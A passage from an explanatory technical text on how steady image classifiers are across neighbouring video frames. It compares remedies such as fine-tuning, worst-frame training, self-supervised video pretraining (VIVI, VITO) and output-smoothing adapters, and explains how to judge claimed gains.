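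To measure the combined effect of viewpoint and lighting, a tester needs images of each object in four conditions. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of objects in the original view and light, 85% after a turn, 90% under a dimmer lamp and 60% with both changes. The turn alone lowers accuracy by 10 points and the dimmer lamp alone by 5. If these effects simply added up, both changes together would lower accuracy by 15 points, but they lower it by 35. A video that goes from a sunny front view to a shaded side view includes only the original condition and the one with both changes, so a tester can't use it to separate the effects of viewpoint and lighting.

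A turntable, a movable lamp and a camera with fixed settings would be enough to photograph the missing conditions. Twelve angles under four lamp positions make 48 photographs per object, or 4,800 for 100 objects. As with frame sets, adding objects would improve the estimate more than adding pictures of the same ones. The tester should also retake some photographs without changing anything, and ask people to name a sample of the objects, each from a single picture shown for a stated time.

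## Training models to be steadier and checking the gain

A developer can train an unsteady classifier further, replace it with one that learned from video, or keep it unchanged and steady its output. Several of these remedies have reduced the accuracy drop. But the drop also shrinks when a model gets worse at recognising the anchors, so a reader needs both of the accuracies used to calculate it, before and after the remedy.

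### Fine-tuning on video frames

The simplest remedy is to continue training an ImageNet classifier on labelled video frames. Shankar and colleagues did this with several networks, replacing ImageNet's classes with the video collection's own. The table gives ResNet-50's anchor accuracy, its pm-10 accuracy and the drop between them in percentage points.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
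|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% → 52.5% (15.0) | 80.8% → 65.7% (15.1) |
| YTBB-Robust | 57.0% → 43.8% (13.2) | 91.4% → 82.0% (9.4) |

Fine-tuning raised both anchor and pm-10 accuracy by about 13 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, so the drop between them stayed the same. The gains on YTBB-Robust were much larger, probably in good part because ImageNet's labels fit the YouTube classes so poorly. The drop also shrank there, but this is weak evidence of greater steadiness because the error rate rose more in relative terms. From the anchor to the pm-10 measure, it rose by about 30% before fine-tuning (from 43.0% to 56.2%) and more than doubled afterward (from 8.6% to 18.0%).

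For ImageNet-Vid, Shankar and colleagues trained on every frame of the training videos, so the network saw long runs of neighbouring frames, thousands in all. For YouTube, they trained only on anchors, so it saw no neighbours. This makes it more surprising that the drop shrank on YouTube but stayed the same on ImageNet-Vid. Ordinary training treats each frame as a separate example, and its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) doesn't depend on whether two neighbouring frames get the same answer.

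ResNet-50 started with an unusually small drop, so its result may understate how much fine-tuning can help. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the drop shrank from 15.8 to 14.6 points for ResNet-152, from 19.0 to 17.0 for a version of VGG-16, and from 17.4 to 13.7 for AlexNet. On YTBB-Robust, it shrank for all eight networks except AlexNet, whose drop grew from 14.8 to 16.2 points.

Shankar and colleagues also tried giving the network more information by training it as a detector, with the location of each object. To use the detector as a classifier, they took the label of its most confident box. It scored 77.6% on the anchors and 65.4% on pm-10. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 had almost the same pm-10 accuracy, so the detector's smaller drop is almost entirely due to its lower accuracy on the anchors.

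### Training on the worst nearby frame

Fine-tuning reduces the average error over all frames, while pm-10 accuracy depends on the worst frame in each set. Shankar and colleagues therefore tried a loss that matches the score:

loss for frame xₜ = max { L(f(x), yₜ) : x within k frames of xₜ and with the same label }

L is the ordinary loss on one frame. If L is 0.1 on 19 nearby frames and 3.0 on the twentieth, the network learns only from the twentieth. The idea of training on the input with the highest loss comes from adversarial training.

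The drop shrank to 6.4 points, but the network became far less accurate. Shankar and colleagues report that the two accuracies fell by 31.3 and 22.7 points, and that the drop narrowed from 15.1 to 6.4. These figures use different baselines: the losses are relative to the ImageNet-trained network and the narrowing is relative to the fine-tuned one. Here is the whole comparison with the fine-tuned network:

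| | Fine-tuned | Worst-frame training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on anchors | 80.8% | 36.2% | −44.6 |
| pm-10 accuracy | 65.7% | 29.8% | −35.9 |
| Accuracy drop | 15.1 | 6.4 | −8.7 |

Shankar and colleagues still call the loss a promising direction, but the strength of the evidence depends on the scale used to compare accuracies. The network trained with this loss keeps 82% of its anchor accuracy on pm-10, hardly more than the fine-tuned network's 81%, which suggests that its accuracy drops less because it starts lower. On the log-odds scale, however, it does much better than expected for a network with such low accuracy.

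The collapse may have occurred because nobody had reviewed the training frames for similarity. The hardest frame within ten frames of the current one may show a blurred or half-hidden animal, and a network that learns mostly from such frames gets few clear examples. A developer could test this by training only on reviewed neighbours, or by mixing the worst-frame loss with the average loss. The developer could also average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, as Wortsman and colleagues did with CLIP.

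### General-purpose regularisers

Regularisers are restrictions that discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely. Gu and colleagues tested whether any of them, or a related form of adversarial training, would make networks steadier on neighbouring frames. They tried six techniques, with 25 settings for each:

- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right label.
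- Clean logit squeezing penalises large class scores (logits).
- Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two unaltered images.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of an image and its adversarial copy.
- Sigmoid outputs give each class its own yes-or-no probability, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

None of these methods improved all 12 network designs. The conditional accuracy gains Gu and colleagues report are 0.8% for MobileNet-V1 with adversarial logit pairing, 1.2% for ResNet-152 with weight decay, 1.0% for VGG-19 with clean logit pairing, and 1.3% for VGG-19 with squeezing.

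If these gains are real, they matter more than their size suggests, because conditional accuracy is already within about 3% of perfect. But six techniques and 12 designs make 72 combinations, and a few would probably show a gain this large by luck. The networks' ordinary accuracy also varied by up to 1.2% from the original, and more accurate networks tend to have higher conditional accuracy.

### Learning from unlabelled video

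Unlabelled video is plentiful, and it contains a useful hint: frames from the same few seconds usually show the same things. A contrastive objective uses this hint by training a network to give similar features to two frames from one clip and different features to frames from other videos. (Features are the list of numbers that the network computes before it chooses a label.) A common version is

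loss = −ln [ e^s(a,b) / ( e^s(a,b) + Σ e^s(a,n) ) ]

Here a and b are frames from the same clip, each n is a frame from another video, and s is a similarity score between two frames' features. Suppose s is 4 for the matching pair and 1 and 2 for two other frames. The fraction is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 7.4) = 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the matching pair scored only 2, the loss would be 0.86. A network that gave every image the same features would be perfectly stable, but all three scores would be equal and the loss would be ln 3, or 1.10. The frames from other videos therefore keep the network from becoming stable in this way.

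*Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea at several levels in a method called VIVI. VIVI trains the network to give similar features to frames from one continuous shot, and to make the features of later shots predictable from those of earlier ones. The data came from 3.7 million YouTube videos, and for the robustness test the network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs at the same time.

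| | Accuracy on anchors | pm-10 accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 68.0% | 49.9% | 18.1 |
| ImageNet and VIVI | 62.2% | 46.3% | 15.9 |

Tschannen and colleagues call the second network slightly more robust but acknowledge that the difference is within the error bars. They also compare the effect with that of fine-tuning on video, but the comparison holds only for the drop from original to pm-10 accuracy, since fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's pm-10 accuracy itself by 13.2 points and VIVI lowered it by 3.6.

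The spacing of the training frames may have limited the benefit, because the network was trained on larger changes than the test contains. Tschannen and colleagues took one frame per second, so even adjacent training frames were about three times as far apart in time as an anchor and its most distant neighbour in most of the test videos.

In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) used frames closer together in time. Their method, VITO, draws frames at random from a 2.56-second clip, then crops, flips, blurs and recolours them. Two such frames are 0.85 seconds apart on average, and about a quarter of the pairs are less than a third of a second apart. VITO also learns which parts of a frame to focus on, because two frames of a busy scene may have only one object in common.

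The choice of videos mattered too. Parthasarathy and colleagues looked for 5,000 clips for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and kept those in which an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised the class in at least one of the first 100 frames. About 1.18 million of the 5 million clips passed. VITO therefore depends indirectly on ImageNet's labels, although its training objective doesn't use them. The table compares VITO with other networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

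| Training | Anchors → pm-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 67.7% → 52.4% | 15.3 |
| DINO, ImageNet without labels | 65.2% → 52.0% | 13.2 |
| VITO, video | 70.6% → 57.2% | 13.4 |
| VIVI, video | 57.9% → 36.5% | 21.4 |
| CycleCon, video | 50.4% → 30.1% | 20.3 |

VITO has the highest accuracy on both measures. Its pm-10 accuracy is 4.8 points above that of the network trained with labels, of which 2.9 points come from recognising more anchors and 1.9 from a smaller drop. The smaller drop could be due to chance, since the difference is within the margin of about 2.9 points calculated earlier. DINO's drop is just as small, although it learned only from still images. The low scores of VIVI and CycleCon suggest that learning from video is not enough by itself. (This VIVI network is evidently not the one that Tschannen and colleagues tested, because its scores are much lower.)

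Shankar and colleagues picked the anchor frames at random, and pm-10 uses the model's worst frame, which may be right next to the anchor. Parthasarathy and colleagues misdescribe the test when they call the anchor the "cleanest frame capturing the object" and treat pm-10 as accuracy at the largest distance in time. VITO's lead grows from about three points on the anchors to about five on pm-10, so it classifies every frame correctly in more sets, but this isn't evidence that it handles frames further apart in time better.

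### Stabilising a finished model

Smoothing adjusts the classifier's output and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. In the example from the section on scoring, even a live majority vote over the current frame and the previous two would raise model B's pm-10 accuracy from 0% to 100%, as long as its errors are at least three frames apart. Model A's accuracy would stay at 90%.

A more selective system can smooth only where the evidence is good. *Albireo*, for instance, keeps an object through a missed detection only if it recently detected that object with high confidence.

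Dutson and colleagues place the smoothing inside the network as well as on its output. They define stability as

stability = −E[ Σₜ δ( f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁) ) ]

where δ is the distance between the outputs on successive frames and E is the average over videos. A model that never changes its output gets the highest possible value, zero, so the training penalty described in the first section also counts errors.

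Their adapters are small modules attached to a trained network whose own weights stay fixed. Each module uses the moving average explained earlier to blend a current value with its smoothed value from the previous frame. A fixed average smooths every value equally. In the better versions, a small controller network compares the current frame with the previous one and sets the amount of smoothing for each value, so it can smooth a still background heavily and a new object hardly at all. The most elaborate version also uses nearby positions in the previous frame, so it can follow a moving object.

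The controller made a clear difference in image enhancement. A fixed average on the output reduced instability by about a third but lowered image quality from 30.9 to 29.3 decibels (higher is better). The most elaborate adapter reduced instability by nearly as much and kept quality at 31.0. In noise removal, fixed smoothing inside the network made the output less stable. That network estimates the noise in each frame and subtracts it. The noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging the estimates left more of it in the picture.

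Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, is the closest of these tasks to classification. On video from a computer game, the adapters reduced the share of pixels that changed label between frames from 7.9% to 5.9%. Pixel accuracy barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.1%. On video with random black and white specks added, the adapters raised accuracy from 30.0% to 89.4%, though Dutson and colleagues had trained them on the same kind of damage.

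They did not measure flicker in ordinary image classification. Their one classification test used a ResNet-50 to classify objects as human or not in frames altered by an attacker. Adapters raised its accuracy from 77.0% to 88.8%, but only the adapters had been trained on attacked frames.

### Steady wrong answers

The stability penalty can give a model a lower loss for missing a real event than for detecting it. Suppose an object is visible for one frame, so the correct outputs are 0, 1, 0. These outputs change twice, which adds 2λ to the loss, where λ is the weight on stability. Answering 0 throughout adds 1 for the error. At λ = 0.4 the correct outputs have the lower loss (0.8 against 1), but at λ = 0.6 their loss is 1.2, so missing the object gives the lower loss. The two losses are equal at λ = 1/2, the limit given in the first section. When Dutson and colleagues set λ to 8 for training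 sequences of eight frames, the outputs became almost constant.

A small λ doesn't remove the risk. If a model can't recognise a squirrel, it is penalised less for answering "rabbit" on every frame than for switching between "rabbit" and "cat". The segmentation result may partly reflect this. The share of wrong pixels stayed almost the same while the labels changed less often, so the remaining errors probably lasted longer or kept the same wrong label. Longer errors in fewer places would improve pm-k accuracy, as with model A.

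Frame sets expose this problem poorly because the same object stays in view throughout. Suppose software ran ResNet-50 on the first frame of each set and repeated that answer for the rest. The frames are about equally hard, so the answer would be right in roughly 67.5% of sets. Pm-10 accuracy would rise from 52.5% to about 67.5% and the drop would disappear, even though the network would recognise objects no better.

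### Penalising only the wrong changes

With labels for every frame, a developer can avoid penalising a model for responding to real changes. During training, *Time2General* (2026), a video segmentation method, penalises the total change in class probabilities between two frames, but only at pixels whose correct label stayed the same. If "squirrel" falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and "rabbit" rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.4, or zero if a rabbit has replaced the squirrel. The method compares frames one, two, four and more steps apart, so it also discourages slow drift in the predictions. ImageNet-Vid has labels for every frame, so a developer could try the same penalty on an image classifier.

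A model's estimates of depth or surface direction should be compared across frames at the same point on the object, which may have moved. *From Frames to Sequences* (2026) finds matching points with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves. The method follows a point to the next frame and back, and ignores it if it doesn't return close to where it started.

### Learning during use

Another approach keeps training the model as it processes the video. No labels are available then, so the model trains on a task that needs none, such as reconstructing the current frame, and this adjusts the layers it also uses for its main task. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023), the model starts each frame with its weights from the previous one and trains on the current frame and a few before it. It outperformed a fixed model on four tasks. It even outperformed a version trained on the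 entire video in advance, apparently because the most recent frames are the most relevant.

Training on every frame takes a lot of computation. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) reduces the computation by processing only three frames at a time and having the model control when it adapts.

Better accuracy on each frame doesn't guarantee steadier answers. Constantly updating the model's weights could make its answers flicker, because it may process two identical frames with slightly different weights. A tester could check for this by showing the model the same frame repeatedly with updates switched on.

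### How to judge a claimed gain

Both accuracies should come from the same baseline, which should match the new model in everything except the remedy. Three ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s, from Shankar, Parthasarathy and Tschannen and their colleagues, scored similarly on the anchors (67.5%, 67.7% and 68.0%), but their drops were 15.0, 15.3 and 18.1 points. VIVI's drop of 15.9 points is an improvement on the last of these but slightly worse than the other two. Training each version several times would show how much of a gain comes from the random starting point. Dutson and colleagues trained one of their adapters eight times, and its results varied by less than 0.5% around the average.

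The next step is to compare models at equal accuracy. The rough log-odds line from the section on effective robustness predicts the pm-10 accuracy of a standard network from its anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust:

| Network | Anchors | Predicted pm-10 | Actual pm-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 49.9% | 52.5% | +2.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 80.8% | 66.9% | 65.7% | −1.2 |
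| After worst-frame training | 36.2% | 21.4% | 29.8% | +8.4 |
| VIVI's baseline | 68.0% | 50.5% | 49.9% | −0.6 |
| VIVI with ImageNet | 62.2% | 44.1% | 46.3% | +2.2 |
| VITO's baseline | 67.7% | 50.2% | 52.4% | +2.2 |
| VITO | 70.6% | 53.5% | 57.2% | +3.7 |
| DINO | 65.2% | 47.3% | 52.0% | +4.7 |

Each difference has a margin of error of at least two points, so only the largest ones mean much. Fine-tuning made ResNet-50 more accurate but, by this measure, no steadier. VITO improved on its baseline in both pm-10 accuracy and effective robustness, though effective robustness rose by only 1.5 points. VITO is still a better choice than DINO because it gets every frame right in more sets.

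Test videos should not supply frames for training or for choosing settings. If a developer used the test frames to pick the best of Gu and colleagues' 25 settings, the winning score would be too high. A model that learns during use is a partial exception, since it may train on unlabelled test frames, but only on those it has already reached.

Different videos from the same collection still share its style and choice of classes, so a stricter test would be to fine-tune a network on ImageNet-Vid and measure both accuracies on YTBB-Robust, using only the classes the two collections share. The test would then be repeated with the collections swapped. If the drop shrank only on the collection used for training, the network would have adapted to that footage without becoming steadier in general.

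Models that retain information from earlier frames need a different procedure. The tester should play each video in order from the beginning, including the frames that reviewers rejected, but score only the accepted frames. The model should be reset between videos. The tester should also run the model on footage in which the correct label changes at a known frame, such as when a squirrel leaves and a rabbit arrives. Comparing how many frames the model takes to change its label with and without the stabiliser shows how much delay the stabiliser adds.
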